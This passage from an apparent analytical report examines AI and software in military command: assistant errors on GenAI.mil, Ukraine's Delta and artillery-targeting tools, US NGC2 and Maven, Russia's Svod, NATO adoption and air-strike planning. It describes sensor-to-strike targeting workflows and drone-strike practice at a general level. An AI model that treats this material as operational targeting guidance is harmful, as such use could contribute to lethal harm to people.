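| Assistant, with justification | 8 | 20.3 |

The assistant matched the lowest of the four analysts' scores, which the paper's summary describes as matching the human score. The other three analysts got everything right. The 7.1-minute time is for the version that gives no reasons, although the paper calls justifications essential for auditing an answer. When it gave justifications, the assistant was slower than the analyst who had the same score.

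These results come from the best of three models the researchers tried. The smallest model got seven answers right when it gave only a letter and five when it had to write an explanation first. The researchers suspect that an early mistake in the explanation led to a wrong answer. But they also changed the model's randomness setting between the two runs, and a difference of two questions could easily be chance. All three models date from 2024 or early 2025 and are small enough to run on a laptop, so a current model on better hardware would probably do better.

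No analyst used the assistant in this study. The four analysts wrote a full reconnaissance report by hand and rated the task's mental demand at 6.0 out of 7, which gives a baseline. The researchers plan to have the same analysts repeat the task with the assistant. If they find it easier the second time, practice may be part of the reason. The test covered knowledge of waves and antennas, so it did not measure whether the assistant can recognise a radar in a picture.

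### Mistakes that start in one person's draft

A very accurate assistant can still put errors into many documents. Suppose it gets 99 percent of facts right, its errors are independent, and a situation report contains twenty facts. About 18 percent of the reports will then contain at least one error. A division that receives ten such reports a day has an 87 percent chance of receiving at least one with an error. If the officers writing the reports check their drafts and catch nine errors in ten, that chance falls to 18 percent.

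GenAI.mil carries a reminder to double-check everything it provides, according to Joint Base San Antonio. Following that advice is harder than it sounds because an assistant smooths the clumsy sentences and fills the gaps that used to be signs that an author had been in a hurry. It does this whether or not the author has read the text.

A model can cite a paragraph that doesn't exist, or a real paragraph that doesn't support the claim, as Johansson and Riihonen saw with Copilot. The second error is worse for a busy reader, who may confirm that the paragraph exists and check no further. A genuine source can also be the wrong one. At the launch, a defence official told DefenseScoop that Gemini on the portal drew on stored web pages unless the user switched this off, and that the average user wouldn't know to look for the setting. Limiting the search to approved documents, as the recruiters'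 chatbot does, avoids that problem, but someone still has to keep the documents current.

Lopez, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, suggests that three models on one portal let users get "a first, second and third opinion". That will catch some mistakes, but the models are not independent sources, because they learned from much of the same public text. If the captain pastes the same faulty message into all three, they may all repeat its errors.

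Sensitive data can end up in the wrong place even when everyone uses the official tool. Navy guidance bans personal and health information from GenAI.mil, yet troops use the portal to write performance reviews and award recommendations, which are about named people. To follow the rules, the writer has to remove identifying details and put them back afterwards. OpenAI says that data on the portal stays inside the government's systems and does not train its public models. That protects against leaks outside the government, but the information may still be on a network that isn't cleared to hold it.

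The output can also be more sensitive than anything the user entered. Garrett Lee of the software company Broadcom described a hypothetical case in MeriTalk in which an organisation gives an AI system its maintenance schedules, supply records, equipment readiness and deployment data, each properly protected. Someone then asks which units are most likely to have readiness problems in the next 60 days. The answer lists military weaknesses that did not appear in any of the files. An officer could create such a document on an unclassified network without breaking any rule about what to upload.

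Few users have had training in any of this. Stanley's May figures were 30,000 people trained and 1.2 million users, or one trained person for every forty users. By June, 50,000 had signed up for training, and there was a waiting list. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the Pentagon office for responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts as of February. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that the shortage could make it harder to teach the force how AI works and what its limits are.

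An error becomes harder to find as a draft moves up the chain of command. In the invented flood example, the division's staff officer may paste ten brigade reports into an assistant and ask for a one-page summary. The summary combines the 280 people at the school into a total of 1,900 in shelters and leaves out the school's name. The general reading it would reasonably assume that a captain had checked the figure and a staff officer had checked it again. To find the mistake, someone would have to go back to the original 22 messages, which nobody above the brigade has seen.

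## What changes in units at the front?

A company or brigade in contact with the enemy needs a single shared map, a quick way to request artillery or drones, and software that keeps working when the connection drops. A corps or theatre headquarters can run a platform such as Maven for analysts at desks with good networks. At the front, the same information has to fit on a phone or a cheap tablet, and the person holding it may have only a minute to look.

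Without shared software, a target report passes through many people before anyone fires. James Andreasen, an American helicopter instructor who spent six months with the US mission that supports Ukraine, describes the usual American sequence in Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works*. A drone crew sees a vehicle, reports its position by voice or chat, and sends a screenshot to a staff section. Somebody types the target into the command post's map, and somebody else may type it again into the artillery's software. If part of this happens on a classified network, the drone crew and the company commander may have no terminal that shows the result. The vehicle may have moved under trees before all this is done.

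### Kropyva, GIS Arta and Delta

Ukraine's best-known programs for this problem grew out of the war in Donbas, which began in 2014. The artillery uses one called Kropyva. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri, traces it to volunteers who wanted to replace paper maps and hand calculation. Kropyva runs on simple tablets, works offline or over a weak connection, and calculates how to aim a gun to hit a marked position. Because Ukraine fires propellant charges from many countries, some updates include corrections for the common ones.

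GIS Arta matches targets to guns. According to New America's *How Ukraine's "Uber for Artillery" is Leading the Software War Against Russia*, a user picks a target on a touchscreen and the program highlights the batteries within range. It also considers ammunition, so a mortar team may be matched with troops in the open and an artillery unit with a vehicle. Guns in several places can fire at the same target together.

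Delta began as a shared map built by Aerorozvidka, a volunteer drone group. The defence ministry took it over in 2023, and in August 2025 the defence minister ordered its use at every level of the defence forces. Each symbol on the map opens a record with a picture, a time, earlier sightings and the handle of whoever reported it, so a strike crew can message that person to ask whether the target is still there. Other modules stream drone video (Vezha), manage targets from sighting to strike (Target Hub) and schedule drone flights so that crews don't jam each other (Mission Control). In the war's third year, CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* found that Delta and Kropyva exchanged data but were not fully integrated.

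Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*, reports that troops add over 8 million objects to the map every month and that Delta carries more than 75,000 video streams a day. The earlier CSIS paper gave 600,000 enemy objects a month, though the two counts may not cover the same things. Troops logged just over 200,000 strikes in June 2026, almost double January's 105,798. The ministry gives units bonuses for strikes confirmed in Delta, so part of the increase may be better record-keeping. The strike total includes enemy drones that Ukrainian units shot down, and it may include hits by several crews on the same howitzer before it stops working.

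### From a sighting to a strike

In *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon*, New York Times reporters Méheut and Konovalova (2026) followed one attack from the underground command post of a Ukrainian assault regiment. In the drone video, a red frame appeared around a Russian soldier running along a tree line. A duty officer entered the coordinates, and Delta marked the location on the map for every unit nearby. Three attack drones were in the air within minutes. The first missed, so the officer sent the location and a video of the attack to drone teams from two other units.

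In Andreasen's account, an operator watches thirty video feeds in Vezha while a program called Avengers searches others in the background and flags probable vehicles. If a vehicle appears in a red frame, AI most likely drew the frame. A person then looks at the picture, labels the object only as precisely as the picture allows ("car", "howitzer", "unknown") and publishes it to the map.

Most of the later steps use ordinary software. Delta stores the record and sends alerts, GIS Arta compares distances and ammunition, and Kropyva works out the ballistics. During an artillery strike, the drone crew reports where the first round landed so that the gunners can correct their aim. AI may be used again on an attack drone, where a vision program can keep tracking the target through the last seconds of flight if jamming breaks the video link.

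The AI centre at Ukraine's defence ministry has built SPECTR, a chat assistant connected to Delta. The centre's head told Méheut and Konovalova in August 2026 that commanders would soon try it when planning attacks.

Several people have estimated how much time such tools save, but they timed different parts of the process. The table covers the three Ukrainian programs already discussed and two others. Armor coordinates fire for Ukrainian armoured units. Glaz/Groza is a Russian program that turns a drone operator's click on a target into firing data. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* describes it as fairly widespread by August 2025.

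| Tool | What the figure times | Before | With the tool | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta, one Ukrainian battalion | Report of an enemy position to first artillery rounds | At least 20 minutes | 3 to 5 minutes | The battalion's chief of staff, to Méheut and Konovalova |
| GIS Arta | Finding a target to issuing the fire mission | Not given | 30 to 45 seconds at best | New America |
| Armor | Coordination between scouts, command and guns | Over 25 minutes | 5 to 7 minutes (aim) | Kostiuk and colleagues |
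| Glaz/Groza | Detection to impact | Hours | A few minutes | CSIS |

The GIS Arta figure leaves out the time the crew needs to load and aim after the gun gets its task. The battalion's figure is the most useful because it covers the whole interval up to the first shot. But it is one officer's estimate, and over the same years Ukraine also gained far more drones and satellite internet. None of the four figures comes with a count of wrong targets. Andreasen proposes a better measure for exercises, which is the time from detection to a *correct* decision to engage.

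Most of the saving probably comes from the ordinary software, because nobody has to retype coordinates or wait for a distant headquarters to pass on a report. AI helps mainly by finding objects in video that nobody was watching.

### Why an operator gives the last command

Ukraine's defence ministry says that Avengers finds 70 percent of the enemy vehicles and equipment visible in the video it processes, taking about 2.2 seconds for each. United24 Media's *AI-Powered Battle Network* reports that developers were still working on detection at night. The 70 percent figure does not account for false alerts or for vehicles hidden from cameras by netting.

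Developers who work close to the fighting give a lower figure. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because the rest are still camouflaged. Both figures can be right, since Matviyuk was describing attack drones and included hidden targets in his count. He expects automatic targeting to do better in a massive offensive, where vehicles are moving in the open.

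Aero Center, like every other Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times, leaves the final strike command to an operator. Matviyuk says this is to avoid hitting civilians. *Smart weapons*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes the same rule, though the ministry also wants every drone at the front to have computer vision.

Skill is another reason to keep a person at the controls. Andreasen found that experienced pilots often fly the last stretch by hand because they hit more often than the tracking software does. A good pilot can choose the exact aim point and notice when the software has locked onto the wrong thing. The operator is a weaker safeguard against earlier mistakes, such as an outdated coordinate, because even a well-flown drone will then go to the wrong place.

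### Working over a bad connection

Delta keeps its data on servers abroad, where Russian strikes can't reach them, but soldiers need an internet connection to use it. Starlink, SpaceX's satellite service, provides most of that access. Kostiuk and colleagues put the number of terminals in Ukraine at about 5,000 in spring 2022 and as many as 200,000 by October 2025. Russian forces learned to spot the terminals by their white casing and heat, so Ukrainian units began to bury and camouflage them.

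The larger weakness is that one company decides where Starlink works. Ukraine has tested the European-backed OneWeb network, but its terminals are bulkier and it can't yet carry drone video for as many users. Units therefore combine Starlink with mobile networks, radio relays and processing on local devices, and plan for the link to fail.

Local copies help, but they go out of date. Suppose a company loses its link at 2 p.m. and its tablets keep showing the last map they received. At 3 p.m. a friendly patrol enters a wood where the map still shows a Russian mortar. Unless each marker shows its age, or somebody reaches the company by radio, the company may call for fire on the patrol. For this reason, Andreasen wants American units to train with old tracks, duplicate reports, decoys and compromised accounts.

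Ordinary phones are also easy to attack. Russian troops relied on AlpineQuest, a hiking app, for maps, and in early 2025 a doctored version circulated that secretly sent out users' locations, contacts and files. Delta's developers offer Ukrainian troops an encrypted area on their phones that an administrator can wipe remotely, although using it was still voluntary when CSIS described it.

### American, British and Russian systems

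The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control, or NGC2, is meant to replace separate programs for artillery, supply and airspace with a single set of data shared by everyone from the individual soldier to the corps. Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll told the Senate in May 2026 that Delta puts every drone, sensor and weapon on a single network, and added, "Ours does not." The defence company Anduril built a prototype with the 4th Infantry Division, and Lockheed Martin built another with the 25th.

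On 5 September 2025 the Army's chief technology officer, Gabriele Chiulli, signed a memo that called the early Anduril prototype a "very high risk". BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025) reports that any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance, and that the system kept no log of what they did. It also ran outside companies' applications that the Army had not checked. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three more each had over 200 vulnerabilities still to assess. Anyone who captured a tablet that was still logged in could have read whatever the division had stored, and nobody could have traced what they opened.

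The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, replied that the memo was part of a process for finding and fixing such problems. Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot, and Palantir, a partner in the project, said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. According to Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, the Army said it had reduced several of the risks. By August 2026, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026), every application went through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before use. These assurances all come from the Army and its suppliers, so a new assessment by Chiulli's office, compared with the first, would be stronger evidence.

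Field tests have given mixed results. In one late-2025 exercise, the 4th Infantry Division met 11 of 13 critical objectives, according to The Washington Times (2025). The largest test involved about 10,000 soldiers in the Californian desert for ten days in July 2026. Afterwards, U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026) announced that NGC2 was ready to spread across the force and had shortened the path from sensor to weapon, but gave no times. In DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026), a reporter who spent four days there gives a more mixed account. Soldiers liked the live location tracking and some of the AI applications, but equipment overheated, and some soldiers kept antennas working by covering them with T-shirts soaked in iced water. Connections also dropped fairly often, and some applications lacked data they needed.

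The first new recipient will be a corps headquarters. Joe Welch, who runs the programme, said that data and applications for higher headquarters are easier to supply than the radios and small computers that lower units need. The radios and small computers, which the front depends on most, are therefore the furthest from finished.

Britain's Asgard is similarly meant to connect sensors, decision software and strike weapons so that the army can hit targets sooner and from further away. The British Army took a prototype to the Hedgehog exercise in Estonia in May 2025. The government presents it as a step towards a "digital targeting web", which its 2025 defence review recommended having in place by 2027. Using the prototype in the field shows that soldiers can operate it, but to find out whether it makes them faster or more accurate, the army would need to compare them with a similar unit using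 older tools.

Russia announced Svod in August 2025, with the stated aim of combining drone, satellite and reconnaissance data into one secure picture for officers from platoon level upwards. In Sotak's interview *ИИ уже стал фактором военного превосходства*, which the newspaper Kommersant published in November 2026, deputy defence minister Dmitry Shcherbinin said that all six Russian force groupings were using it to some extent by September. According to the minister in TASS's *Russia’s Svod system keeps troops informed*, Svod's main job is to collect reports from detection systems and show them on a map. The commander then chooses the weapon.

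NATO C2COE's *Russian SVOD and Tactical C2 Integration* concludes that Svod, despite its AI label, mostly filters data and ranks targets, and that jamming could quickly remove its advantage. An earlier Russian system appeared in exercises in 2016 and reached production by 2018, then failed in the field because of unreliable data links and poor resistance to jamming. Nobody outside Russia seems to have published a test of Svod, so faster decisions are still only an aim.

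### Who gets to decide

*The Autonomous Conductor?*, an essay from the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, links Svod to a weakness in Russian command, where officers could not make timely decisions in individual engagements. Shared data should let lower levels of command respond sooner. The essay warns that it may be unclear who is responsible for a strike when many connected units and a ranking program all shape it, and that an enemy could feed false data into the network.

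The best evidence that a shared picture lets junior commanders act alone comes from Ukraine. Andreasen reports that higher commanders set boundaries, priorities and restrictions in advance, and that the commander responsible for an area can then attack a valid target with any available weapon. In the command post that Méheut and Konovalova visited, the duty officer passed the target sideways to two other units, and they mention no higher headquarters.

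At a training centre in Germany, a platoon-sized Ukrainian element stopped an American armoured brigade. Andreasen credits the Delta software, delegated authority and direct contact between crews. The Ukrainians also had specialised drone teams and years of combat experience, so the exercise can't isolate the software's effect. Andreasen also wants the US Army to buy Delta, which is a reason to seek other accounts of the exercise.

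People far from the fighting can see the same map. Mission Control produces dashboards for every level from a company to the General Staff and the ministry, and higher commanders can redirect a strike. Suppose a brigade commander watching a live feed sees a squad lying still behind a wall and orders it forward. The squad leader may have stopped because of a machine gun that the drone's camera can't see. Delta and Vezha make such an order easy to give, but neither Andreasen nor the Times reporters describe a senior officer giving one, so there is evidence so far only that the tools allow this kind of detailed interference.

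Senior leaders can also influence crews without giving orders. If a bonus scheme pays well for one kind of target, drone teams have a reason to look for it first, even when the local commander needs something else. Russia has begun linking each drone pilot's footage to a personal number, which lets instructors track that pilot's performance over time.

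## What changes in a corps, theatre or alliance headquarters?

A corps or theatre headquarters has better networks than a company at the front, but must keep track of far more. Its staff may handle hundreds of targets a day, along with the aircraft, guns, fuel and ammunition to attack them. American and NATO headquarters now use Maven for part of this work. The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which sends troops to crises at short notice, did the most to develop it for this purpose, and most of the published evidence comes from there.

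### How the XVIII Airborne Corps learned to use Maven

According to the national security site Lawfare, Project Maven grew out of a demonstration. A colleague of Drew Cukor, the project's first leader, paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on drone video, and the software put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. The demonstration impressed the deputy defence secretary, Robert Work, who approved the project in April 2017.

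The Army first gave the work to an intelligence brigade. Cukor wanted to connect the people who study the enemy more closely with the people who fire weapons, and found an ally in Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, an artillery officer at the XVIII Airborne Corps. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a case study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how the corps then developed the system.

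After the poor first test in August 2020, the corps kept trying new versions in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which progressed from simple simulations to units firing live rounds at practice targets. Developers worked in 90-day cycles timed to the exercises, so the corps soon tested each new version. The corps set goals instead of fixed requirements and sometimes had several companies attempt the same task. At least 21 companies took part, and some of the people Probasco interviewed put the number as high as 70. Palantir joined as a subcontractor and later became one of the two main contractors.

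The companies' engineers sat beside soldiers during exercises and deployed with them. When soldiers noticed that a change in the weather had made an algorithm perform worse, they told the developers, who improved it. Many soldiers at first doubted that AI would be useful for artillery. With experience, some learned to switch an algorithm off when they saw its accuracy fall. This is an example of calibrated trust, which rises and falls with a system's accuracy in the case at hand. But these soldiers had helped to build the system, an opportunity most later users have not had.

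General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project at the corps, judged it by how efficiently the corps could attack targets rather than by whether the software met its development milestones. That freed the team to change direction, but moving the money from intelligence analysis to artillery caused friction between the two communities. Some companies also worked at a loss or before they had a signed contract, which a small startup can't do for long.

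### Did 20 people do the work of 2,000?

The most quoted claim about Maven, that 20 people now do targeting work that took 2,000 in 2003, comes from Probasco's case study. Using Maven, the corps matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's time-critical targeting cell, which dealt with urgent targets and which many people consider the most efficient in US military history. The corps's cell had roughly 20 people, while the 2003 cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

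This compares staff numbers, not speed. If 20 people match what 2,000 did in the same time, each is a hundred times as productive, but the cell does not produce targets any faster. Probasco gives no times per target and no error rates for either cell.

The two numbers also seem to count different things. The 20 are the members of a cell, while the 2,000 are the staff that a cell could draw on. Maven also depends on people outside the cell, including the companies' engineers and the workers who label its training images. Probasco does not explain whom either number includes. If 180 people elsewhere supported the corps' cell, for example, the ratio would be ten to one.

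The 2003 cell worked in a real war, against an enemy who could hide, move and shoot back, while the corps matched it in exercises. Satellites and military networks had also improved over nearly two decades, so Maven can't account for the whole difference. The study came out of a formal partnership between CSET, the corps and a Johns Hopkins University laboratory. The corps gave the researchers data and access, but the study cites no source for either figure, 20 or 2,000.

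Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco made a broader claim in 2026. They write that Maven cut the people needed for the "targeting cycle" from 2,000 to 20, and they use "20 do the work of 2,000" as a standard for other kinds of staff work. A large saving is believable because much of the old process consisted of copying information and asking other offices for it, but the evidence doesn't support a precise ratio of a hundred to one. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also warn that such savings may lead commanders to cut the people and time that hard judgements still need, and may leave a headquarters less able to cope when the software fails.

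Army leaders hope that firing units using Maven will eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour, each one choosing or dismissing a target. A cell of 20 people would then have 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision. If three people had to look at each target, they would have 24 seconds each. That is enough time to look at a picture and its date, but not to phone another unit and ask about the target.

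### Where the 72 hours of the air tasking cycle go

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco look for similar savings in two other kinds of staff work, planning air strikes and resupplying artillery. The software they propose does not exist yet, so its benefits are predictions. But the two cases show in detail where a headquarters spends its time.

The 72-hour air tasking cycle dates from the Vietnam War. American doctrine confirmed it in 2018, as did an Air Force manual in 2024.

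| Stage | Hours before flying starts | What the staff produces | What software might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 72 to 60 | A directive for the day's air operations | Not part of the proposal |
| Choosing targets | 60 to 36 | A ranked target list | Keep one current list in place of each command's own copy |
| Matching weapons and aircraft to targets | 48 to 18 | A master attack plan | Gather the information and build the schedule |
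| Writing the orders | 18 to 12 | The air tasking order, airspace rules and special instructions | Fill in the documents |
| Flying | 0, for 24 hours | The missions themselves | Existing tools already help |
| Assessment | During and after flying | Reports on damage and effects | Existing tools already help |

Choosing targets takes a full day, partly because staff work from separate copies of the list. Classification rules and poor connections often mean that not everyone can open the same file on a shared drive. The list then closes 36 hours before the first aircraft takes off.

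Matching weapons and aircraft to targets takes the longest. Planners first decide which weapon each target needs. Squadrons usually promise a set number of aircraft with a standard weapon load, and the air operations centre assigns them to targets. If a target needs an unusual load, there is a round of calls with the squadron. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco would leave the choice of weapon to people and use software to show them which weapons, aircraft and crews are available.

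Planners then schedule all the strikes and their support together, because several strikes may need the same escorts, aircraft to jam enemy radar, tankers for refuelling or rescue team on call. Ten aircraft can be assigned to ten targets, one to each, in more than 3.6 million ways. Parcel companies use software to solve problems like this every day, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think similar software could produce a first schedule in minutes.

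It might help even more with late changes. Suppose that, 20 hours before flying starts, the commander wants to hit a missile store instead of a bridge. The aircraft assigned to the bridge now needs a tanker in a different place, so another strike that was sharing the tanker has to leave later, and by then its escort has another job. A planner can work through one change by hand, but not dozens in the time available. The few aircraft that commanders keep on call for unexpected targets can't handle that many changes either. Software could calculate the effects of each change and offer the planner several ways to adjust.

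The last planning stage turns the schedule into orders that give each aircraft its call signs, radio frequencies and refuelling times. The Air Force already has software that generates these orders. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect a newer system to make this stage nearly automatic, followed by human review.

They say that software could speed up steps that now take 60 of the 72 hours. The three middle stages do add up to 60 hours (24, 30 and 6), but the first two overlap by 12 hours, so together they take only 48. Guidance takes the first 12 hours, and the last 12 fall between issuing the order and flying. Even if software did the middle stages instantly, the cycle would still take 24 hours unless commanders and squadrons also worked faster.

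Their most specific estimate is for scheduling, which might take a few hours instead of 12 to 18. If it took four, the whole cycle would shrink to 58–64 hours. That would help, but commanders would still wait more than two days for a planned strike. The parcel comparison is also limited, because the fastest route may be best for a delivery van, but a bomber that takes it every day becomes easy to shoot down.

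### Keeping the guns supplied

If Maven helps artillery fire sooner, the guns also run out of ammunition sooner. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco divide resupply into four steps.

1. Planners forecast how much ammunition the guns will need. Maven already holds the planned targets, which are the basis for this forecast.
2. Units report what they have left and what they expect to use over the next one to three days. The Army is building a digital tool to replace the present reports, which are often incomplete.
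3. The staff checks the reports, finds out what the depots hold and writes an order. If Maven also tracked depots and trucks, it could keep a draft order up to date for a commander to approve.
4. Planners choose trucks and routes, and coordinate with every unit whose area the convoy will cross. For this, Maven would need a live map of roads and threats. Army engineers are developing tools of this kind.

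A late report can leave a battery without shells. In an invented example, a battery reports 600 shells at 6 a.m., and planners expect it to fire 50 an hour, so its stock should last until 6 p.m. Delivery takes seven hours, so they plan to order more at 11 a.m. But targets appear faster than expected, and the battery fires 80 shells an hour, so it will run out at 1:30 p.m. The next report arrives at 10 a.m. Even if the staff orders at once, the new shells arrive at 5 p.m., three and a half hours after the battery runs out.

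Using only current data and subtraction, the software could track the battery's stock after each fire mission and warn the staff at 7 a.m. An order sent then would arrive at 2 p.m., which would cut the gap to half an hour.

### Why data about one's own forces is the main obstacle

The software for both cases would be a large job, but companies already run systems of similar size. Getting the data is harder. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the example of a target that needs four long-range missiles. A squadron has two available pilots and two available aircraft that can carry two missiles each. The plan looks ready, but the software has no data on whether either pilot is currently qualified to use that missile. Only the squadron has that information, so somebody has to call and ask.

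The US military has improved its sharing of intelligence and of its own units' locations over the past twenty years. It has made much less progress with everyday facts, such as how many shells a depot holds, which drivers are free and where the spare parts are. Units treat these as their own administrative records, and some worry that others will misunderstand the data or find errors in it. These worries are reasonable, since a spreadsheet that makes sense to the sergeant who keeps it may mislead a planner at a distant headquarters.

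A Pentagon strategy review identified the problem twenty years ago. The department issued new guidance on sharing data in 2021 and again in January 2026. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think support from the top has never been stronger, but earlier orders had such support too. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's digital and AI chief, conceded that the department is "really good" at tactical uses of data but not at connecting its supply chains. Stanley runs the office responsible for fixing this, which makes his admission more credible.

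Since 7 July 2026, every Marine Corps unit has had to report its operations and activities through ODIN, a tool inside Maven (Terrill, 2026, *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool*). Marines used to write situation reports as documents, which each headquarters then compiled and passed on. Now they enter separate pieces of data, and the software combines them into one display for commanders.

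This should save a lot of copying, but a fixed form has less room for explanation than a written report. Suppose a company has eight of its ten trucks working, but those eight share one spare tyre. An officer writing a report might mention the tyre. If the form has a field only for the number of working trucks, the commander sees 80 percent and may send the company on a long drive. ODIN also won't by itself give planners the ammunition counts and pilot qualifications they lack, because it covers operations, activities and investments.

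### From one corps to every American command

When Probasco wrote in 2024, Maven's future was uncertain. It depended largely on temporary research funding, and the version the XVIII Airborne Corps used was not a "program of record", the Pentagon's term for an established programme with stable funding.

That changed with a letter from the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, on 9 March 2026. According to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, Feinberg ordered Maven to become a program of record by the end of September, moved its oversight from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to the Pentagon's digital and AI office, and gave the Army responsibility for future contracts with Palantir. The ceiling on Palantir's contract had already risen from $480 million in 2024 to $1.3 billion in May 2025. Harper confirmed the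 order on 22 September, eight days before the deadline, but did not report that the change had happened.

User numbers have grown quickly, although officials have not always counted in the same way.

| Date | Users | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | "Tens of thousands" | Palantir's technology chief, to Congress, in Newsmax |
| May 2025 | 20,000 active users | The director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco |
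| January 2026 | About 50,000 | Pentagon research official James Mazol, in Harper |
| May 2026 | Over 50,000 | Stanley, in written testimony to Congress |
| September 2026 | Over 100,000 | Mazol, in Harper |

Palantir's 2024 figure looks high next to the agency's count a year later, perhaps because Palantir included people who had an account but rarely used it. Mazol linked the growth in 2026 to the war with Iran. But if Stanley's May figure was current, most of the new users joined after the first two months of the war. None of the figures shows how often people used the system or what they used it for.

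Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say, without giving a source, that every US combatant command had licences by early 2026. Their claim fits the other evidence. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) described American combatant commands worldwide as heavy users, and Mazol said in September 2026 that the Pentagon was extending Maven to all commands and the National Guard Bureau.

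Until October 2026, the Marine Corps limited Maven to certain units and the military's secret network. A licence that began on 1 October opened it to the whole service, including reserves, on any network a Marine is cleared to use. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that about 5,500 Marines had used it in the month before an August training event. The Army has told its staff college to teach Maven in the main course for field-grade officers (majors and above).

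Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" other data-analysis systems, according to Stanley (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). Its growth requires more computing power. Mazol called this one of the Pentagon's biggest challenges, because the Pentagon can't train models on classified data in ordinary commercial data centres.

### NATO

NATO's operational command agreed to buy its own version of Maven in spring 2025, and Breaking Defense reported that the command would begin using it within 30 days. A NATO admiral told Janes (2026) that by March 2026 the system was installed at the joint headquarters in Brunssum in the Netherlands, and that the one in Norfolk, Virginia, was due to receive it in April or May. NATO (2026) announced that the system had reached "full technical operational capability" on 22 June and had approval to run on the alliance's classified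 network. This means that the software met the command's requirements, but it does not show that staffs made better decisions with it. In one exercise, NATO tested using the system to write the exercise script and generate the opposing side's responses.

An alliance also has to control the use of each member's information. SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability* describes how NATO's Maven team does this. A country that contributes a commercial satellite picture may mark it "not for targeting". People used to have to remember that rule, but the team can now tag the picture so that it doesn't appear in the targeting displays.

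The tag prevents one kind of mistake but could cause another. If a tagged picture shows that families have moved into a building on the target list, the tag could hide it from everyone working on targets, the people who most need to see it. NATO would need a way for an intelligence officer to pass on the warning without passing on the picture.

NATO's system had more than 10,000 users by mid-2026. A team of eight ran the project, with plans to double in size. The project's director, the American colonel Arnel David, rejects the criticism that NATO has given up control to a US company. NATO owns the data, keeps it on its own servers and decides when to update the software, and the system can run AI models from other companies, such as France's Mistral. This protects the data and makes it easier to change models, but NATO would still have to replace Palantir's platform if the company or the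 US government stopped supporting it. Individual members are also buying Maven. *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026) reported on 30 November that Poland had signed a contract for it.

### China

Published evidence on China's use of AI for command is much thinner. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe Ukraine's and Israel's "adoption" of decision-support systems, but only China's "experimentation" with them, at both the strategic and tactical levels. They cite *China's Military AI Wish List*, a February 2026 CSET study that covers command, communications, surveillance and targeting. As its title suggests, the study is about what the Chinese military wants, which is weak evidence of what its headquarters use every day.

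The difference between "adoption" and "experimentation" may partly reflect how much each country publishes. American officials give Maven's user numbers at public conferences and let researchers watch exercises where soldiers test it, so a Chinese staff officer can learn a good deal about how an American corps uses AI. American analysts know much less about the tools Chinese staff officers use.

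## Could AI advise national leaders on war and escalation?

A headquarters that checks hundreds of targets a day can find out how often its software is right, but a head of government may face one or two decisions about war in a career, each with a different opponent, so there is little to learn from repetition. The leader also has to judge intentions. Satellite pictures can show that a neighbour has moved tanks to the border, but the neighbour has good reasons to hide whether it means to invade or only to frighten.

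People also disagree about what counts as success. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, point out that a government may pursue security, legitimacy, economic advantage and its own political survival at once. How to weigh these aims is a political choice that software cannot settle by looking up the right answer.

### Certainty, risk and uncertainty

Ogîgău-Neamțiu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, sorts military decisions by how much the person deciding can know. Under certainty, each option has a known outcome, as when a computer calculates a shell's path. Under risk, several outcomes are possible, but past data give a fair estimate of their probabilities, as with weather or engine failures. Under uncertainty, nobody can reliably list the outcomes or estimate their probabilities. War is full of uncertainty because the enemy hides, adapts and deceives.

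Most big decisions mix certainty, risk and uncertainty. Suppose a leader is considering an air strike on a missile base. Flight times are close to certain, and tests of the bombs give a fair estimate of the chance of destroying the base. But it is uncertain whether the other side would respond by starting a wider war.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on that last question. If destroying the base is worth 10 points and a wider war would do 100 points of harm, a strike with a 90 percent chance of success is worth making only if the probability of war is below 9 percent. Better planning software might raise the chance of success to 99 percent, but that would raise the limit only to 9.9 percent. If a minister put the harm of the war at 50 points instead, the limit would rise to 18 percent.

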